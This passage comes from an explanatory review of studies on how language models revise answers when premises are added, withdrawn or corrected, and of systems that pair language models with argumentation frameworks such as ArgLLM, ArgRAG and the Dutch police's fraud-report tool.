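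The nine models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, four sizes of Gemma 4, and Qwen3-32B. Sadhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The second column of the table gives accuracy over all the conversations. The other columns cover only default-rule conversations, at points where the model had just answered "yes". That answer should stay the same after a supporting fact and change after a defeating one. The last column shows how often the model, when asked separately, answered that the defeating fact weakened the conclusion.

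| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Right after a supporting fact (%) | Right after a defeating fact (%) | Called the defeating fact weakening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2 | 69.7 | 14.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | over 78.3 | 87.1 | 20.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.8 | 97.6 | 30.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.0 | 97.8 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 77.3 | 54.9 | 66.5 |
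| Gemma 4 12B | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | over 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | over 78.3 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.5 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 73.2 |

Accuracy usually fell as the networks grew. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 93 per cent of the questions about short chains of classes, but 70.5 per cent of those about longer ones.

Sadhu and colleagues measure confirmation bias by subtracting accuracy after defeating facts from accuracy after supporting facts. For GPT-5.1 the gap is 93.5 percentage points. Over both groups of conversations, the gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 cases they could test. But the gap alone does not establish confirmation bias, because a model that repeated its last answer without weighing any evidence would score 100 per cent after supporting facts and zero after defeating ones. The measure also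 leaves out cases in which a model had said "no" and was then given a fact that should have changed its answer to "yes". Those cases would show whether models are slow to change any answer or only a positive one.

Some answers marked wrong may also be reasonable. If the Zibber is an exception to the rule that tools are made of titanium, that undercuts the argument that it is made of titanium without rebutting it. "Unknown" would then be a sensible reply, but in the answer key the conclusion is defeated and the correct answer is "no".

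This may explain GPT-5-mini's odd results. In the conversations about classes, where the instructions say to answer "no" when something explicitly blocks the inheritance, it was right after 99.7 per cent of defeating facts. In the default-rule conversations, where the instructions do not define "no", it was right after only 20.3 per cent. Yet when the correct answer had changed by the end of a default-rule exchange, GPT-5-mini still gave its first answer only 2 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without thinking did so 43 and 48 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini therefore probably often switched to "unknown", although it may also have corrected itself later. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of conversations to the greater variety of updates in the default-rule group.

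The same ambiguity affects the finding that some models recognise a weakening fact and keep their conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini called 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts weakening but gave the expected answer after only 20.3 per cent. If it usually answered "unknown", the two replies do not conflict. The order of the questions gives another reason for doubt. When Sadhu and colleagues asked six models about the fact's effect before the main question, Gemma 4 31B recognised 26.4 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening instead of 97 per cent, and Qwen3-32B without thinking recognised 41.4 per cent instead of 80.3. Much of the apparent recognition therefore depended on having just answered the main question. Sadhu and colleagues did not repeat the test with GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the two models with the largest mismatch. The accuracy gap stayed about the same or grew in all six models,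 and Gemma 4 26B, which had shown none, now had a gap of 25.9 points.

A model that often fails to revise its answer after a defeating fact can still change it after an irrelevant one. In the conversations about classes, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 25.5 per cent of the time after defeating facts. In the easier conversations with branching classes, it switched to a wrong answer after 36 per cent of the irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 did this less than 1 per cent of the time.

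### Withdrawing support and withdrawing a conclusion

The tests described so far add premises without removing any. Someone can also withdraw a premise. In classical logic, a conclusion may then stop following, which is consistent with monotonicity because monotonicity concerns only the addition of premises. But both kinds of change require a reasoner to keep track of which premises support which conclusions.

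Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, give an example in which Anne is blue, Anne is kind, blue people are quiet and kind people are quiet. It follows that Anne is quiet. If someone withdraws "Anne is blue", we should keep the conclusion, because it still follows from her kindness. If someone withdraws "Anne is kind" as well, nothing supports the conclusion and we should drop it. We should still not conclude that Anne is not quiet, because withdrawing a statement is different from denying it. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, a program built in 1979, kept track of such changes by recording the justification for each belief.

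A closed-world reasoner treats "Anne is quiet" as false once it cannot prove the statement. So a test must state whether the answer is "unknown" or "false" when the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement. Park and colleagues found that some models correctly said a statement no longer followed, but then answered "false" even though "unknown" was an option.

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, combines additions and withdrawals. He starts with logic problems whose answers are true, false or uncertain, and makes one small edit to the premises. The edit may add support for a conclusion, add a fact that defeats it, remove its support or add something irrelevant. He distinguishes three ways of failing:

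- Inertia: the model keeps a correct first answer after an edit that should change it.
- Over-flipping: the model changes a correct first answer after an edit that should not affect it.
- Abstention: the model retreats to "uncertain", which can look like caution.

| Model | Problems | Right before the edit (%) | Right after it (%) | Inertia (%) | Over-flipping (%) | Answered "uncertain" after it (%) |
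|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67 | 47 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65 | 45 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95 | 85 | 20 | 10 | 35 |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time an edit added support and wrong every time an edit removed support or defeated the conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B got every removal right, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything. The models are small, and Dhanda tested each on only 20 or 30 problems, without letting it reason before answering. The results show that the three failures occur and that a single accuracy score would hide them, but not how common each one is.

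In this test, removing support always makes the right answer "uncertain", so the test cannot detect a model that gives up a conclusion whenever a premise is removed. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add and remove facts and rules over several turns and find that models often fail to keep their answers consistent. According to Park and colleagues, *ReviseQA* also removes information only where the answer should change. A test of whether models distinguish a conclusion from its support also needs removals after which the conclusion still stands.

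### Who should be chosen?

Park and colleagues' simplest test gives a model three candidates, each with a score. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest-scoring one if nobody has priority. The model chooses, is told to withdraw the statement that gave someone priority, and chooses again. If candidate A had priority at first, a reasoner who mistakenly treats the withdrawal as disqualifying A will now choose the higher-scoring of the other two, even if A has the highest score.

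| Scores | First choice | Right choice after the withdrawal | Choice if A drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 9, B 7, C 5 | A | A | B |
| A 7, B 9, C 5 | A | B | B |

With the first set of scores, A loses the priority but still wins on score, so the answer should remain A. With the second set, B wins. A reasoner who rejects A once its priority is withdrawn gets the second case right and the first wrong, so success in the second case does not show that a model has used the scores correctly. The task also relies on a default assumption that nobody has priority unless the model is told otherwise. Withdrawing "A has priority" leaves open whether A has it, and the model is meant to apply the default and go by the scores.

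Llama 3.1 8B made the right first choice 99.7 per cent of the time, and every other model did so every time. The next table shows how often each model was right after the withdrawal, first when it answered with a single letter and then when it gave a short reason before its answer (chain of thought).

| Model | Letter only, answer should stay (%) | Letter only, answer should change (%) | With reason, answer should stay (%) | With reason, answer should change (%) |
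|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2 | 98.9 | 60.6 | 99.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 99.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 92.6 | 9.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 81.5 |
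| Qwen3-32B | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |

The models averaged 46.7 per cent, but half of them were right less than 30 per cent of the time and the rest more than 60. OLMo 3's scores of 0.2 and 98.9 are almost exactly what a model would get by dropping the candidate who lost priority. Some of the models' written reasons confirm that they do this. In one case the candidate who had lost priority had a score of 837, but Gemma 3 27B chose another for having "the highest score at 774".

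Writing a reason helped most models a great deal, most of all Qwen3-14B, which rose from 17.1 to 97.5 per cent. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B improved when the answer should stay the same but got worse when it should change.

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing problem sets. In bAbI, the model reads reports of where people have moved and has to say where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement follows from facts and rules, as in the example about Anne. These are the average scores after the withdrawal.

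| Problems | Reply format | Answer should stay (%) | Answer should change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | Answer only | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| bAbI | With a reason | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | Answer only | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| FOLIO | With a reason | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | Answer only | 28.6 | 42.3 |
| ProofWriter | With a reason | 41.2 | 58.4 |

These scores are harder to interpret because many first answers were wrong. On ProofWriter, the models were right only 52.7 per cent of the time before any premises were withdrawn. The FOLIO scores also rest on few distinct arguments, because Park and colleagues produced the 500 test cases from 24 originals by changing names, shuffling premises and negating conclusions. In both FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever a withdrawal changes the correct answer, the new answer is "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of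 those cases right.

Instructions helped the models only a little. In a test on five of the models, one instruction was "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." Instructions to judge by the remaining evidence worked best, but they raised accuracy on problems where the answer should stay the same by an average of only 3.2 points across the four problem sets. Instructions simply to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

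Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on 1,000 examples of the priority task, the same five models were right at least 98.8 per cent of the time when the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on the other datasets also raised this score on those datasets, by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But models trained only on the priority task gained 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse on FOLIO. They may have learned a rule for choosing candidates without learning to check what still supports a conclusion.

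### Does the design of the task explain the difference?

Most models in Belief-R held on to their answers, while most in the priority task gave up good answers too easily. The tests used different models, but the results for Qwen3-4B are evidence against that as the explanation, because it erred in different directions on different problems. These are its scores after a premise was withdrawn, when it answered without giving a reason.

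| Problems | Answer should stay (%) | Answer should change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority task | 29.2 | 100.0 |
| FOLIO | 35.6 | 91.0 |
| bAbI | 73.8 | 51.4 |
| ProofWriter | 49.0 | 15.4 |

Qwen3-4B gave up answers it should have kept on the first two sets, but on the last two it did worse where the answer should change. Dhanda likewise found that it never gave the right answer after a conclusion lost its support in his ProofWriter problems. So it makes little sense to call a model stubborn or fickle based on one test.

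The wording of the update may explain part of the contrast with Belief-R, which adds a new conditional without any hint that the earlier answer is in doubt. In the priority task, the model is told to withdraw the statement that led to its answer, which could suggest that the answer was wrong. But all four sets in the table use an instruction to withdraw something, so wording cannot explain why Qwen3-4B performed so differently on them. The available answers may matter too. The priority task always has another candidate answer, whereas in ProofWriter the model has to answer that the evidence doesn't settle whether the statement is true or false. A low ProofWriter score does not prove that a model kept its old answer, because it may have switched from "true" to "false". A fairer comparison would give one model the same problem several times, with a premise added, withdrawn or repeated, and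 record each answer as well as whether it was right.

Correcting a premise means withdrawing one statement and adding another. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with number puzzles in which the model lists every rule that fits the evidence. Suppose there are three candidate rules: the numbers ascend, their sum exceeds 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. We are told that 4, 5, 6 obeys the hidden rule and that 3, 8, 1 does not. The second statement excludes the sum rule, because 3, 8 and 1 add up to 12. If we are then told that 3, 8, 1 does obey the hidden rule, the sum rule returns and the other two are excluded. As with reinstatement, a possibility returns because the evidence against it has been withdrawn.

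Qwen3.5-9B failed to keep a correct list after redundant evidence in 47 per cent of these number puzzles, and failed to update its list after a correction in 60 per cent. In a second set, about faults in electrical circuits, the rates were 43.2 and 62.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues ran each problem three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong, which makes the rates look high. A model that erred independently in 20 per cent of its runs would fail 49 per cent of the problems. A prompt that spelled out the correct procedure did not help, but reinforcement learning on the number puzzles reduced the two failure rates to 6 and 8 per cent on those puzzles, and to 20.0 and 21.4 per cent on the circuit problems, which the model had not trained on. This is much better transfer than Park and colleagues found, perhaps because both sets require the same kind of answer, a list of every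 possibility that the evidence allows.

### Newer models and models that reason first

GPT-5.2, the most recent OpenAI model in these studies, made errors on 20 per cent of 135 number puzzles with irrelevant remarks mixed in. DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors on 31.9 per cent and Qwen3.5-Plus on 46.7 per cent. The ten models that Park and colleagues tested have at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

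Reasoning at length before answering seems to help when the answer can be worked out from the premises. In the default-rule conversations, Qwen3-32B was right after 30.7 per cent of defeating facts without thinking and 87.3 per cent with it. This comparison is more informative than most because the underlying model is the same. But in Belief-R, step-by-step prompting slightly reduced how often GPT-4 Turbo changed its answer as expected, from 16.8 to 13.6 per cent. Careful reasoning cannot raise a model's score if it leads to the classical answer and the answer key records the human one.

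Language models may have a separate difficulty with long series of changes. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models on 2,400 artificial problems, using conditions from the AGM theory of rational belief change, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. After several changes in a row, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs they should have kept. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single change better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster as changes accumulated.

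## Systems that join language models to argumentation frameworks

Several research groups have combined language models with argumentation frameworks, using the model to write or label arguments and a formal procedure to work out which of them stand. Language models revise their conclusions unreliably when premises change, whereas a framework revises them exactly as its definitions require. Somebody has to supply the framework's arguments and attacks, however, and language models can help because they can read ordinary sentences.

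*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) divides the work of systems that join language models to argumentation frameworks into four stages.

1. Construct: a model writes or collects arguments and says how they are related. Her essay supports the claim, and a website that lists the library as closed attacks it.
2. Assess: a model or a fixed rule gives each argument a strength, or ranks the sources.
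3. Compute: a formal procedure works out the final strengths, or which arguments are in an extension.
4. Decide: a threshold turns the result into a verdict, or a model reads the result and gives one.

### Numerical strengths

Many of these systems use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It has arrows for support as well as attack, and each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. A formula then adjusts each score in the light of the argument's supporters and attackers, starting with arguments that have neither and ending with the claim. One popular formula, DF-QuAD, dates from 2016 and works like this:

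1. Combine the attackers into one number. For strengths v and w, it is 1 − (1 − v)(1 − w), and a single attacker keeps its own strength.
2. Combine the supporters in the same way.
3. If support exceeds attack, move the base score towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the difference. If attack exceeds support, move it towards 0 in the same way.

Suppose the claim about the library has a base score of 0.5, the essay supporting it has a strength of 0.8, and the website attacking it has a strength of 0.6. The support exceeds the attack by 0.2 and the base score is 0.5 below the maximum of 1, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The attack only reduces the effect of the support, whereas in Dung's framework it would have defeated the claim because it is unanswered.

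If somebody objects, with strength 0.5, that nobody has updated the website since last term, the website's strength drops to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the claim rises to 0.75. This is a graded form of reinstatement, in which recovery is partial, as in the Dubai experiment. An argument at 0.8 falls to 0.32 under an attack of 0.6, and recovers only to 0.56 when an objection of 0.5 weakens the attacker.

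### ArgLLM and ArgRAG

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced ArgLLM, a system that asks a language model for one short argument for a claim and one against it. It then asks how confident the model is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each makes a compelling case. A deeper version also asks for arguments for and against those two. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength from these scores and a base score for the claim, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim. The verdict is "true" if the final strength is above 0.5. With a neutral base score and only the first two arguments, this happens exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score.

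Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on 500 claims from each of three datasets, which cover common misconceptions, general knowledge that requires some reasoning, and medical exam questions. These results are averages over seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, for the shallower version of ArgLLM.

| Method | Misconceptions (%) | General knowledge (%) | Medicine (%) |
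|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Chain of thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| ArgLLM, neutral base score | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| ArgLLM, model's own base score | 74 | 66 | 58 |

ArgLLM is about as accurate as a direct answer when it uses the model's own confidence as its base score. Without that score, accuracy falls by about six points, so the arguments alone are less informative than the model's direct answer. On the medical claims, GPT-4o, the largest model tested, scored 85 per cent when it answered directly, 83 per cent using ArgLLM with the confidence score, and 74 per cent using ArgLLM without it. Freedman and colleagues accept that ArgLLM's accuracy is only comparable, but argue that its advantage is that its explanations actually determine the verdict.

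Other work has tried to improve the arguments and strengths that these systems use. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found that directly asking the model for an argument's strength worked better than much more complex methods. *MArgE* (2025) merges argument trees from several models and reports higher accuracy than single models or earlier versions of ArgLLM.

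ArgRAG (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents. A search engine retrieves passages about a claim, and a language model labels each as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. The model then identifies which of the relevant passages support or contradict each other. The claim and the passages all start with a strength of 0.5, which is then updated with a formula called quadratic energy. If E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, the argument's strength moves from 0.5 towards 1 when E is positive and towards 0 when E is negative, covering a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the distance.

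In their example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two supporting passages end at 0.52 and 0.61 and a contradicting one at 0.39, so E is 0.74 and the claim ends at about 0.67. A user who distrusts the study behind the first passage and trusts the one behind the contradicting passage can reset the two passages' base scores to 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The claim then drops to 0.46, which changes the verdict to "false".

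Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on health claims and on claims by US presidential candidates, for which the evidence came from Reddit. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, ArgRAG was right on 89.8 per cent of the health claims. The same model scored 83.8 per cent without passages and 67.0 per cent when it read them and answered in the usual way. The corresponding figures for the political claims were 80.4, 72.5 and 71.6 per cent. ArgRAG did better when it included the relations between passages, while the choice of formula made little difference. The usual way of using passages was a weak baseline, since it made the model less accurate than having no passages.

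### Giving the result back to a model

In ArgLLM and ArgRAG, the formula determines the verdict, whereas other systems compute the grounded extension and leave the verdict to a language model. According to Han and colleagues, ArgCheck collects evidence, ranks its sources and uses the accepted evidence to guide a fact-check, while LLM-ASPIC+ extracts priorities between rules and uses the resulting extension to guide the model's answer. LLM-ASPIC+ is the closest of these systems to the logics of conditionals because it uses defeasible rules instead of loose reasons for and against a claim.

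Han and colleagues built Qlt-Arg, which treats each retrieved passage as an argument. One model finds pairs of passages that contradict each other, and another scores each passage for credibility. The more credible passage in a pair attacks the other, and a tie produces no attack. The attack graph therefore has no cycles, so grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give the same extension. A language model then reads all the passages, their scores and a list of the accepted ones before answering.

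One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the report's body said that vomiting had caused the tear. The body scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the body's attack removed the headline from the extension. The model had answered "yes" from the passages alone, but correctly answered "no" after the headline was removed.

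A model can also perform the third stage. In Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues' *ART* (2026), arguments form a tree much as in ArgLLM, but a judge model, rather than a formula, determines their strengths. This loses the main advantage of the other designs, that the same arguments and scores always give the same result.

### A comparison on debates

Han and colleagues also built Qnt-Arg for judging debates. It asks a model to argue from the viewpoint of each speaker in the transcript, instead of asking for one argument on each side. It scores each argument's strength separately from its relevance to its target. The claim's base score comes from a decision model, which returns a score for each possible answer instead of writing text. A version of DF-QuAD adjusted for the extra scores then combines all the scores.

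Han and colleagues tested Qnt-Arg on 2,186 questions from six datasets, such as which side won a debate, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and whether a reply changed someone's mind on Reddit. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its thinking mode off. The table gives overall accuracy for the deeper versions of ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg, and for versions of Qnt-Arg with parts removed or replaced.

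| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.64 |
| Language model alone | 74.38 |
| Majority vote of five answers from the language model | 76.44 |
| Decision model alone | 76.99 |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.41 |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral base score for the claim | 74.75 |
| Qnt-Arg without the separate scores | 76.72 |
| Qnt-Arg with neither feature | 72.37 |
| Language model judges Qnt-Arg's graph instead of the formula | 75.07 |

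ArgLLM's result is lower than it should be because it ran with a neutral base score, the weaker setting in Freedman and colleagues' own tests. But Qnt-Arg without either of its special features still beat ArgLLM by nearly eight points, so building arguments from what the speakers said helps. That version scored two points below the language model alone, though. Much of Qnt-Arg's accuracy, like ArgLLM's, comes from the claim's base score, which a model assigns without any supporting argument.

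The last row is the best evidence for the formal step. The language model was given the same arguments, scores and base score as the formula but was 3.3 points less accurate. The test did not include a model that reasons at length, which might have closed the gap.

Qnt-Arg beat the decision model by 1.42 points, or 31 questions. About 22 of these came from the Supreme Court cases, where a majority vote of five plain answers did better than Qnt-Arg, scoring 83.6 per cent to its 81.0. The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model's confidence was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

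For example, in a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave a score of 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour had gained more audience support. Qnt-Arg's arguments raised the score to 0.49 with two rebuttals switched off. Adding the rebuttals, which attacked arguments against the claim, raised it to 0.53 and made the verdict correct.

### A comparison on fact-checking

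Han and colleagues tested the fact-checking systems on three datasets, giving each system five and then ten passages per question. Each table cell lists the two accuracies in that order.

| Method | CONFACT (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | DeepFact-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no passages | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Language model reads the passages | 76.9 / 78.2 | 76.5 / 78.0 | 84.4 / 83.0 |
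| Decision model reads the passages | 75.9 / 76.3 | 79.5 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 86.0 |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 / 68.7 | 63.5 / 62.3 | 81.0 / 79.5 |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 79.1 / 80.3 | 75.9 / 77.9 | 81.0 / 82.0 |
| Qlt-Arg only where it rejects a passage | 77.1 / 78.4 | 78.0 / 80.5 | 87.5 / 84.0 |

ArgRAG did worse on all three datasets than the language model given no passages, although it had clearly beaten such a model in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The newer model may read conflicting passages better than the older ones did. Reading them raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC by at least 8.5 points, whereas passages mostly lowered accuracy in the earlier tests.

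When used on every question, Qlt-Arg did better than the language model given the passages on only one dataset, CONFACT. One reason is that the grounded extension often contained every passage, which gave the final model no new information. With ten passages, this happened for 73 per cent of the questions in CONFACT, 82 per cent in AVeriTeC and 93.5 per cent in DeepFact-Bench. Han and colleagues therefore tried a filter that uses Qlt-Arg only when the extension excludes at least one passage, and otherwise lets the language model answer from the passages.

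With the filter, Qlt-Arg beat the language model with passages in all six settings, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. The smallest gains appear to come from a single question. Han and colleagues designed the filter after analysing results on these datasets, so it needs a test on new ones. The decision model with passages still did better than Qlt-Arg in two settings.

On CONFACT with ten passages, Qlt-Arg scored 80.33 per cent when its final model read the credibility scores and the list of accepted passages as well as the passages themselves. It scored 78.52 per cent with the passages and scores, 78.23 with the passages alone, and 76.72 with the passages and list, so adding the list without the scores lowered the result.

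### Contesting a verdict

Since the gains in accuracy are small or absent, the main case for these systems is that a person can contest a verdict by changing a named argument. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which ArgLLM wrongly judged a claim false because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. A user who noticed the argument's faulty reasoning could lower its strength to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true". Telling a chatbot that it has made a mistake may also change its answer, but there is no guarantee that the objection will have the right effect.

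Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument that favours a claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and strengthening or adding one that counts against it never raises it. The final strength may still stay the same. For example, if a claim has one supporter and one attacker, both with strength 1, they cancel out, and adding a second attacker makes no difference because the combined attack is already at its maximum. They also show that quadratic energy meets stricter versions of these conditions.

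The guarantee covers the calculation, but a language model still chooses the arguments and the attacks between them. Suppose the library is certainly closed, which gives that argument a strength of 1, and the argument from the essay still has a strength of 0.8. The result for the claim that the student will study in the library depends on which attacks the model includes.

| What the closure attacks | Final strength of the claim |
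|---|---|
| The claim | 0.4 |
| The argument about the essay | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

Only the last result is sensible. To reach it, the model would have to state the closure twice, because ArgLLM's graphs allow each argument only one target. Treating the closure as one reason to weigh against another loses what ASPIC+ expresses as an undercutting attack.

Models do not yet draw such arrows reliably. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, use a pipeline of up to twelve steps to turn a text into a graph, with a separate step for undercutting attacks. They point out that people often leave key premises unstated, and that the same argument can be represented in several ways. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested eleven models on 46 argument tasks. With examples in the prompt, the models averaged 0.486 out of 1 on tasks that involve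 judging perspective, such as whether a statement is for or against a topic. The largest model tested was GPT-4.1, so newer ones may do better.

A user can correct a bad arrow if the system shows it, and Imperial College London lists a web application, ArgLLM-App, that draws the arguments for this purpose. A missing argument is harder to notice, because the user has to know about it already. The base-score setting that makes these systems accurate also makes them harder to contest by argument. A claim that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.5 unless the attack exceeds the support by more than 0.44, and no listed argument explains the 0.9.

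Systems that leave the verdict to a language model give users less control over it. A user of Qlt-Arg can change which passages are in the extension, but the final model may still give the same answer.

Someone must also decide whether a challenge is right, because a user who can set argument strengths freely can get almost any verdict. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that AI systems should not referee such disputes, and that challengers need both the power to demand reasons and access to someone with authority to rule on the case. His example is a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The applicant can argue that the figures are wrong, or that a fair-lending rule should override the bank's threshold. An argument graph can represent both objections, but the bank can still ignore them.

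Freedman and colleagues left tests with people for later work. A useful test would show people wrong verdicts with either an argument graph or an ordinary written explanation, and compare how many errors they find and correct in each case. It should also include correct verdicts, to measure how often people change them to wrong ones.

### Fraud reports at the Dutch police

The Dutch police handle reports of online trade fraud with a system that uses rules and arguments but no language model. Many people who report a seller have had a bad experience but are not victims of a crime, so the system has to ask enough questions to tell the difference. Daphne Odekerken, Floris Bex and colleagues developed the method, and the police were using it by 2020.

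The method is based on ASPIC+ and the grounded extension, and people write the rules in advance. A simplified version might have two:

- Fraud rule: the buyer paid and nothing arrived ⇒ the seller committed fraud.
- Exception rule: the parcel is still in the post ⇒ the fraud rule does not apply.

If the buyer has not paid, no further answer can produce an argument for fraud, so the system can stop asking. If she has paid and nothing has arrived, "fraud" is in the grounded extension, but information about the parcel could still remove it, so the system asks about the parcel. Odekerken and colleagues call a conclusion stable when no further information could change its status. The system keeps asking only while its conclusion could still be withdrawn, which is a practical use of non-monotonic reasoning.

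Checking stability exactly is co-NP-complete, so Odekerken and colleagues use a polynomial-time approximation. It never classifies an unstable conclusion as stable, but it can miss some stable ones, in which case the person is asked a few unnecessary questions. Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues give further algorithms for ASPIC+ with the last-link principle in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*.

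These proofs cover only the reasoning from the rules, not how often the advice matches a prosecutor's judgement, because the rules may misstate the law or the buyer may misdescribe what happened. Still, a lawyer can inspect the rules before anyone uses them, and a corrected rule applies to every later report. In ArgLLM, a correction affects only the current verdict, and the model may write the same bad argument the next time. But the police's rules cover one kind of case, and somebody has to write new rules for every other kind.
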